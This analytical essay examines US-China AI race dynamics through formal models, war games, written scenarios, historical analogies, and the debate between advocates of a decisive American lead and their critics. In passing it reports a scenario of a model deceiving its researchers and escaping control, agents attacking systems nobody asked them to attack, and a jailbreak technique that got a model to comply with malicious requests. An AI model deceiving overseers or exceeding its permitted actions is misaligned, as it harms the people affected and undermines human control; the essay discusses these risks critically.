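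Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the 2013 model. Two states compete, and a higher score makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A number called *decisiveness* sets how much a higher score helps. When decisiveness is 0, the race is a coin toss. By their formula, a state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

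Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a small cut in safety then improves a developer's odds of winning by more. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high; in an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity of 0.9, this happens above a decisiveness of 6. The 2013 warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races in which luck plays little part. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. So openness about capabilities is more worrying if developers can reach advanced AI by applying more computing power to present methods than if someone must first have a new insight.

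Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of taking them while its rival shares the benefit.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states whose knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, whereas in the 2013 model with public information, nothing is more dangerous than a tie. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. Those who are level can win fairly and those far behind give up, but a runner who is slightly behind may see cutting a corner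 as the only hope.

They also found that small improvements in a technology's safety can increase the total risk, because states become willing to use versions they would otherwise have left alone. In one example with low enmity, the total risk dropped once the danger of each full-power use passed about 17%, because the laggard then stopped deploying altogether. Beyond a certain point, however, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk.

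So whether a close race is more dangerous depends on whether the racers can wait, which can't be determined from either model. More recent work adds further features. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. Clancy and Naugle's causal diagram includes the delay between noticing a shortage and fixing it, which differs between chips, water and electricity. They plan to turn the diagram into a working simulation.

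### Simulation games

A formal model needs actors simple enough to put into equations. In a simulation game, people play the actors and can threaten, lie, misunderstand each other and think of moves the designers did not expect.

The longest-running example for AI is *Intelligence Rising*, which grew out of role-play exercises at Oxford and Cambridge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Each game has four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu.

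Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among projects that unlock more advanced AI. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' moves at once, taking into account their budgets and their "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, the facilitator usually rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, and the team's safety research affects the odds.

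Several patterns recurred across the games. Companies almost always raced when research was public. They stressed safety when talking to governments but put most of their effort into capabilities, then hurriedly bought the missing safety technologies at the end. Teams stole each other's models and research secrets so often that some players found late in the game that their earlier successes had given them no advantage. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending for everyone. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Interruptions to the chip supply, mostly caused by conflict over Taiwan, slowed progress but didn't stop it. The best endings followed early agreements with strict verification, though even then dice rolls usually decided the outcome.

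Some of these patterns come from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments usually fell behind. The alliances between governments and their own companies are more interesting. Facilitators introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but their players often sat at one table and planned everything together without being told to.

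Even that evidence is about the players, most of whom were young, educated Europeans and North Americans. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Players acting as the Chinese government tended to give priority to safe AI. This may reflect Beijing's priorities, or only those of Western players interested in AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues openly acknowledge such problems. Three of the four designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They describe how frequently things happened with phrases such as "often" and "in most games", without giving counts.

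The game's designers set a faster pace of AI progress than they expected, to challenge players' assumptions, and actual progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to their own forecasts. But they gave the company roles to technology giants, and start-ups went on to build many of the best models.

RAND, an American research organisation, uses shorter exercises to study how officials might respond to a crisis. Ten to sixteen people play senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. They receive a briefing, discuss what to advise the president, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

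*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In all four runs, their advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If they suspected China, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in shutting down networks. They could hardly do both, so they asked for ways to trace an attack quickly and for measures that would make sense whoever was behind it, such as isolating compromised data centres.

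The Two Moonshots scenario deals more directly with a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought that the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it made relations between the two countries somewhat less stable. Those more worried about the safety of the technology were willing to give up part of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise could not show which group was right, but it did show that their disagreement depended partly on whether being first brings a lasting advantage.

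Unlike *Intelligence Rising*, RAND's exercises have no Chinese team to respond to what the Americans do, because China's moves are scripted. They are therefore better suited to finding gaps in a government's preparations than to studying how a race unfolds. By October 2025, Girven, who works on the series, had counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) covers exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials in each country.

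A game's result is not a forecast, so even if half of several hundred games ended in war, that would not mean a 50% chance of war. The designers choose the crisis, so the number of games that include a rogue AI does not show how likely one is. The players are not the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis, they do not have to live with the consequences, and they know that the game is about to end.

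Organisers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. They might tell half the groups that the American lead is three months and the other half that it is two years, and keep the rest of the game the same. With enough groups, the difference in their advice would show how much beliefs about the lead affect it, at least among people like the players. RAND intends to look for trends once it has run individual scenarios often enough.

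### Written scenarios

A written scenario follows one possible course of events in detail. The author has to say who acts, what they know at the time and what they do next. Vague ideas that seem reasonable often turn out to be implausible once these details are filled in. For example, an author who expects the government to step in has to specify which official gives what order, and in which month.

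Some authors use *nearcasting*, the analyst Holden Karnofsky's term for asking what to do if the crucial events happen in a world much like today's (Stein-Perlman, 2023, *Framing AI strategy*). The assumption is partly a convenience, but it lets them write about real institutions and then ask how a later world would differ.

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, narrowing the company's lead. When its researchers find signs that the newest model is deceiving them, the company and the government fear that China will overtake them if they slow down. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and regains control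 of its models, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

The story makes a dynamic easy to see: theft reduces a lead, a smaller lead makes caution look riskier, and the warning signs appear just when nobody wants to act on them. Armstrong and colleagues' formula follows the same pattern, since the leader's safety falls as D falls. Showing a dynamic clearly does not make the story's events likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers tend to overestimate that chance because vivid details make a story more convincing.

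Even the date in the title is easy to misread. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explains that 2027 was the team's modal forecast for superhuman AI, the single most likely year, and not the median. The two can be years apart. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still think superhuman AI will more likely than not come after 2030.

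That sequel also uses scenarios as a kind of experiment. It changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*, keeps the timeline fixed and works out how events would differ. But it also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important, so a reader cannot tell how much of the new ending comes from these smaller changes. RAND has instead tried to avoid relying on a single storyline by writing eight short scenarios for a world with AGI. In one, decentralised development strengthens America's rivals; in another, centralised development strengthens the United States; and in a third, a large malfunction leads the world to halt development.

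The forecasts behind *AI 2027* can be checked against events. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved them sharply earlier. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Previously, even the earliest of their forecasts gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

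Forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

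Underestimates were already common before this period. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which predictions about AI benchmarks for 2024 and 2025 were all too low. This record is a good reason not to dismiss a scenario just because it predicts fast progress. The evidence is less independent than it looks, however, because one unexpected burst of progress makes every cautious forecast wrong at once. Todd's examples also concern test scores and revenue, while the events in *AI 2027* depend mostly on what spies, presidents and deceptive models do. A good record on benchmarks is little evidence about any of them. *AI 2027* could be right that superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and still be wrong about everything the two governments do.

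### Historical analogy

Analysts invent models, games and scenarios, but they can also study events that happened. The hard part is choosing which events to use and deciding what they have in common with AI.

Writers most often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed and why, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international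 control of atomic energy, failed, but it shows that governments once seriously considered such control.

The review probably makes the analogy look somewhat better than it is. Hatz included only works that made recommendations and studied a nuclear case closely, and writers who think the analogy worthless have little reason to do either.

A historical analogy is more reliable when the cause of the past result is also present in the new case. Several of the proposals that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, as an essential input that governments could control. The comparison holds for chips, which are scarce physical objects made in a few factories, but not for a finished AI model, which a thief can copy. So the analogy gives some support to controls on chip exports, but it doesn't help a government whose best model has already leaked.

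Even when the comparison is sound, historians may disagree about the lesson. Hatz describes three studies of secrecy in the early nuclear period, which together offer support both to people who want more secrecy about AI and to people who want less. Toby Ord stresses that Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos, and concludes that developers cannot leave safety research until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind. Katja Grace examines Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret and finds that they had limited or ambiguous success. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy damaged deliberation and the trust that cooperation required.

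The phrase "arms race" implies that one side's gain is usually the other's loss, as in a contest over weapons. But a medical discovery in China can save American lives. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a particular weapon, and that many prefer "technology race". In the 2013 model, calling the competition an arms race amounts to setting enmity close to 1. In the worked example above, with a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.2 to 1 increased the chance of disaster from 0 to 0.8.

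The *missile gap* of the late 1950s is a more specific and in some ways better precedent. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to the figures that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. The United States kept building anyway, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

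Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of a race with private information, in which a state that believes it is behind takes more risks. They argue that the Soviet leaders expected the Americans to give up once they thought they were far behind. The example fits the model awkwardly because no state in the model can be deceived. Each state either knows the truth about its rival or knows only the range of possibilities, whereas the Americans held a definite but false belief that a Soviet bluff had encouraged.

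The formula from 2013 gives an idea of how much such a mistake could increase the risk of disaster. With enmity of 1 and a true lead of 0.8, a well-informed leader would choose safety of 0.8 and face a 20% chance of disaster. If it wrongly believed that its rival had caught up, it would drop all its precautions and make disaster certain. Better information would make the race much safer in this case, contrary to the paper's headline result, because it would correct a false belief and not just fill a gap in knowledge.

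Governments can overestimate or underestimate their rivals. The United States built the atomic bomb out of fear that Germany would build one, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. But the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and the launch of Sputnik in 1957 came as a shock. In these cases, governments made large decisions on poor estimates of what their rivals could do. Anyone can test the AI models that a rival releases, which was never possible with Soviet missiles, but governments can still misjudge models that a laboratory keeps to itself, and rivals can still bluff about them.

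## The view that the United States must keep a decisive lead

Like the more aggressive players in RAND's exercises, some AI executives, researchers and congressional advisers believe that being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and that the United States must secure it. The best known are Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. Their argument has five premises:

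1. Transformative AI, which Amodei describes as AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, is only a few years away.
2. Compute is the main limit on who can build it. Talent, data and ideas matter too, but are not enough without chips.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips.
4. The first country to build transformative AI gains a lasting advantage, because AI speeds up weapons research, industry and the development of better AI.
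5. A world led by democracies is better than one led by the Chinese Communist Party.

Proponents conclude that the United States should deny China compute and move fast, but this conclusion depends on all five premises. If transformative AI is decades away, for example, export controls mostly give China a reason and the time to make its own chips. Without the premise about democracies, the argument would give China an equally good reason to race.

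### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, a book-length series of essays arguing that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. Its military case for keeping a lead relies on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks the leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. But because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, the comparison requires Aschenbrenner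 to assume that robot factories could turn new inventions into armies almost as fast as AI produced the inventions.

Aschenbrenner did not expect a shortage of chips to stop China. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100, and China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and thought Chinese spies could easily steal American algorithms. He welcomed export controls but thought the most urgent task was to secure American laboratories against theft.

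In November 2024, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) opened by calling on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI supplies, which would put the project's orders ahead of other customers'. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". A crash programme is easiest to justify if China has one too, and analysts disagree about whether it does.

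A year later, the first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposed denying technology to China through a single agency that would deal with Chinese evasion of export controls and sanctions. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from silicon wafers to model weights.

By then, Amodei had made chips central to the argument. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American models at a low reported cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that efficiency made the controls more important.

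Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If someone finds a way to halve the cost of any given result, a developer could reach 40% for $5 million. But smarter models are so valuable that developers keep spending as much as they can afford, and get a better model for their money. Once rivals adopt the same improvement, the developer with more chips is ahead again.

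Amodei guessed that such improvements cut costs about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's low cost was roughly on trend. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which Amodei thought was a third to a half as many as the major American companies had. Its success was therefore weak evidence about how a laboratory with far fewer chips would do.

Amodei expected transformative AI to need millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, the world would be *bipolar*, with powerful AI on both sides, and China might pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, the world would be *unipolar*, at least for a while. He thought it possible that the United States and its allies could then make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI.

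Amodei also thought smuggling would stay small, because even $10 billion of purchases would be hard to hide. But Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly used restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their flagship models, with no need for smuggling. This was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026, Amodei was still arguing that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" in the critical period (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

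### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, sets out two possible results of current policy:

| In 2028 | Commanding American lead | Near parity |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | Tighter chip controls, action against copying, faster adoption | Loopholes stay open, or Washington loosens controls |
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
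| Adoption | American AI becomes the backbone of the world economy | China puts slightly weaker models to use faster, including in its armed forces |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies repair their weaknesses and make Chinese intrusion harder | Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure in most countries |
| World markets | Chinese AI companies compete only in a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |

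If the United States had a commanding lead, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would use the time to set rules for AI. Near parity would be similar to the present, since Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead. Anthropic mainly fears that a gap of today's size will persist when models are much more powerful.

Anthropic describes the competition as a continuing contest over the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It warns that calling this a race can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won. In its view, intelligence matters most. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find more algorithmic improvements, and this advantage compounds as AI does more of the research. Anthropic therefore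 thinks a lead established by 2028 could last, even though the contest has no finish line.

To secure that lead, it wants governments to act in three areas:

- **Chips.** Stop smuggling, restrict access through foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing, and pay for more enforcement.
- **Models.** Make clear that *distillation attacks* are illegal, and help companies share information about them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.
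- **Exports.** Promote American chips and models abroad before cheaper Chinese ones take the market.

Washington has since adopted some of this programme. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a Commerce Department rule from November 2026 that restricts Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres.

### A lead as time and a lead as power

Some people want the lead because it would give the United States power over its rivals. The Commission's AGI recommendation reflects this view, since both measures it proposes are meant to reach AGI first and neither is about safety. Others want the lead because it would give developers time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wants it for both reasons. He expects that developers may have to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their compute to alignment research. In his view, they could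 "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do this, but would not dare to with a lead of only two months.

The two groups can agree on chip controls and still disagree about how to use the lead. If a country is 24 months ahead and uses six of those months for safety work, its lead shrinks to 18 months. Someone who wants the lead because it provides time would consider that a good use of it, while someone who wants it for power would object to losing a quarter of the advantage.

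Amodei now wants to use some of the US lead to slow AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Another was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

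Amodei hopes that slowing down would provide an extra year or two for alignment work. Anthropic wants to secure a lead of about that length, so the delay could use up the whole lead if China did not slow down as well. Rhodium Group infers that the United States can slow down and keep its lead only if something also slows China, so caution at home depends on strict controls. Amodei has thus kept the original conclusion about denying compute but heavily qualified the one about moving fast.

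### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner thinks it "fanciful" to expect a safety treaty before the contest is settled. If a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking the treaty, and each would expect the other to try. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained them little.

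Aschenbrenner therefore proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal, since a desperate rival might attack. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. He expects China to agree because it could no longer win.

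The precedent for such a deal is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which countries got help with civilian nuclear technology if they did not build weapons. But that regime mainly restricted countries that had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union kept its arsenal. China would have to accept lasting inferiority to the country that enforced the deal and rely only on an American promise for protection. The timing is also risky, because Aschenbrenner expects a strong temptation to attack the leader's data centres just before its advantage becomes irreversible.

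Amodei and Anthropic propose a milder approach. In 2025, Amodei wrote that China should share in the benefits of AI for science and medicine, and that the aim was only to prevent it from gaining military dominance. Anthropic supports holding safety talks with Chinese experts now, although it expects such talks to go better when the American lead is large.

### Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic's paper two weeks after it appeared. His *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and questions seven of its assumptions, which bear on different premises of the argument.

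Ding first questions the claim that transformative AI will arrive within two years and that only actions taken before then will count. He points out that Amodei earlier gave a date of 2026 or 2027, that Anthropic's paper is about 2028, and that he has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. But Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI to *have arrived* by 2028, which is consistent with Amodei's date. Forecasters without Anthropic's stake, including the AI Futures Project in November, have also moved their dates closer. Ding has a stronger point about what happens after the invention, which applies even if transformative AI arrives soon. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls may do more harm than good.

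Ding says least about the argument's premises on compute. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to distillation. Ding replies that a broad campaign against distillation could hurt American developers, and that a company which paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books is a poor messenger. Neither point shows that Anthropic is wrong about the facts, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But if a laboratory can copy results that it lacked the chips to discover, compute limits it less than the argument assumes. Anthropic answers that effective distillation also takes a minimum amount of compute.

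Three of the objections concern the lasting advantage. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and that electricity took decades to change armed forces. Even a team of three engineers at OpenAI that had AI write all the code for a product spent every Friday, for a time, cleaning up bad output. Ding's objection is a good one against predictions about whole armies and economies, but it is weaker for hacking, which a small agency can do without reorganising anything else. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in Firefox in one month than it had fixed in all of 2025, and an attacker could search for the same bugs. AI research is also concentrated in a few companies, and a reader of ChinAI complained that Ding barely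 considers the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

Ding also denies that China would win on adoption if its models were about as good as American ones. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding's research finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. Anthropic could answer that the Communist Party can order its police and army to adopt AI regardless of what ordinary businesses do. But Anthropic's main evidence is official plans, such as the "AI+" programme, which don't show how much adoption will follow. Ding's argument is stronger, and if the United States would stay ahead in adoption even with equally good models, a large lead in models is less valuable.

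Anthropic also claims that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Ding sees "some validity" in this, because Chinese rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government. But the rules are unclear about who must report, and the ministry that receives the reports may be unable to handle the volume. Ding also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. The best reply is that who gets access first matters even if AI helps both equally. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners first, so defenders could start repairing their software before most attackers had anything similar.

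Ding objects to the premise about democracies because Anthropic offers only two futures, one led by democracies and one by authoritarians, and leaves out the possibilities that strict controls fail or that China falls behind even under loose ones. Ding also thinks the argument repeats the mistake of those who once expected the internet to spread democracy, since buying Chinese technology need not turn a country into an autocracy. Countries also do not face a choice between two separate national systems. The American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though it treats this as a danger.

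The premise can hold even if most of this is true, because it requires only that the Chinese Communist Party would do serious harm with the most powerful AI, at home or against other countries. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services already use facial recognition and biometric data for mass repression. Aschenbrenner adds that dictators have always depended on people who might refuse to obey, and that obedient robot police and soldiers would remove this limit on their power. Ding shares the concern about surveillance, but thinks it is a big leap to conclude that Chinese parity in AI would entrench repression around the world.

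The last objection is to the claim that a lead makes AI development safer. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without enough testing. Ding is not convinced that a large lead is safer, and quotes the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that adding teams can reduce danger when information is private and ability matters a lot. That finding is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. When capabilities are public, the same model supports Anthropic's argument, because a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions. Ding could have cited a later model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a competitor slightly behind may take more risks than one that is level.

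Anthropic's own evidence is compatible with that worry. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek was behind at the time, so this result gives no reason to think that falling further behind would make Chinese developers more careful. Ding adds that tighter chip controls could damage cooperation on safety, particularly if governments later want to use the chips themselves to verify agreements.

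### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Chip controls and laws against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and export promotion would help it sell abroad. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company is preparing to go public and advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. According to Lawfare, Aschenbrenner was likewise raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis of his essays.

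This is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not show that the argument is unsound. Whether Huawei can make enough chips, or whether a lead would last, does not depend on who profits. Nvidia has an equally large interest in the opposite conclusion, because it wants to sell chips to China. People with no shares to sell also want to preserve the lead. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported support for doing so from both parties at a congressional hearing in June.

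The interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how many fraudulent accounts Chinese laboratories have opened with Anthropic or how much Anthropic's models speed up its research. It may also affect how much criticism gets published. Ding was surprised that the paper provoked so little debate, and suggested that many of those best qualified to criticise it, including former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy, now work for Anthropic or hope to.

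## The view that racing leaves every side worse off

Some philosophers and AI governance researchers think that a race to superintelligence would harm every country in it, including the winner. They argue from national self-interest, so a government need not care about humanity as a whole to accept their conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions that make winning attractive but argue that the same assumptions make the race likely to end in disaster.

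### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman find two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, the country's military power would have to grow suddenly and be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up. The second assumption is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. These assumptions imply three dangers, and a country would have to avoid all three to benefit from winning the race.

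Racing could lead to war. A government that expects the leader to gain total military superiority has a reason to attack first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres that it hopes will not lead to nuclear war. If its spies can steal the leader's new models, it can keep pace without fighting, but then the leader gains little by racing. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid an attack and find a problem with each. If the rival does not understand what is at stake, the leader has nobody to race. If the leader tries to keep its progress secret, a project of that size is hard to hide. If the rival expects to win, the race is too close for either side to spend time on safety.

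The first of those answers is too hasty, because a government might race if it expects its rival to understand the stakes later and wants to be far ahead by then. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI in this way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that a preventive war would come early. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. The risk would be much greater if the leading country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to prevent a rival from dominating it.

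Another danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's, so the harm would be enormous. Katzke and Futerman think the assumed sudden leap would also make loss of control more likely, because methods that worked on earlier systems might fail on much stronger ones and researchers would have little time to find new methods. But they take no position on how likely it is overall. Even a sudden leap may be fairly safe if alignment turns out to be easy.

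The last danger remains even if alignment is solved. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country that their country had over others, and could use it to stage a coup. An advocate of an American lead could reply that American institutions would have some chance of restraining these people. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese dominance if the United States stayed a liberal democracy. Their argument is therefore a reason to value victory less, but it does not show that victory is no better than defeat. An international project would concentrate power too, though perhaps with less haste and secrecy.

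Katzke and Futerman also object specifically to a race to superintelligence, and write that the United States can seek a general technological advantage over China without one. Someone who wants tighter chip controls and slower development, as Amodei now does, can accept much of their argument.

### How much depends on alignment

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing: being overtaken, war, and losing control of AI. The United States could be overtaken because at most one country can win. That risk is more serious if China is not yet racing, because the United States could provoke a race and then lose it.

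Katzke and Futerman stress rational calculation as a cause of war, while Rendall and colleagues worry more about mistakes. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think. A weaker nuclear power might even let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.

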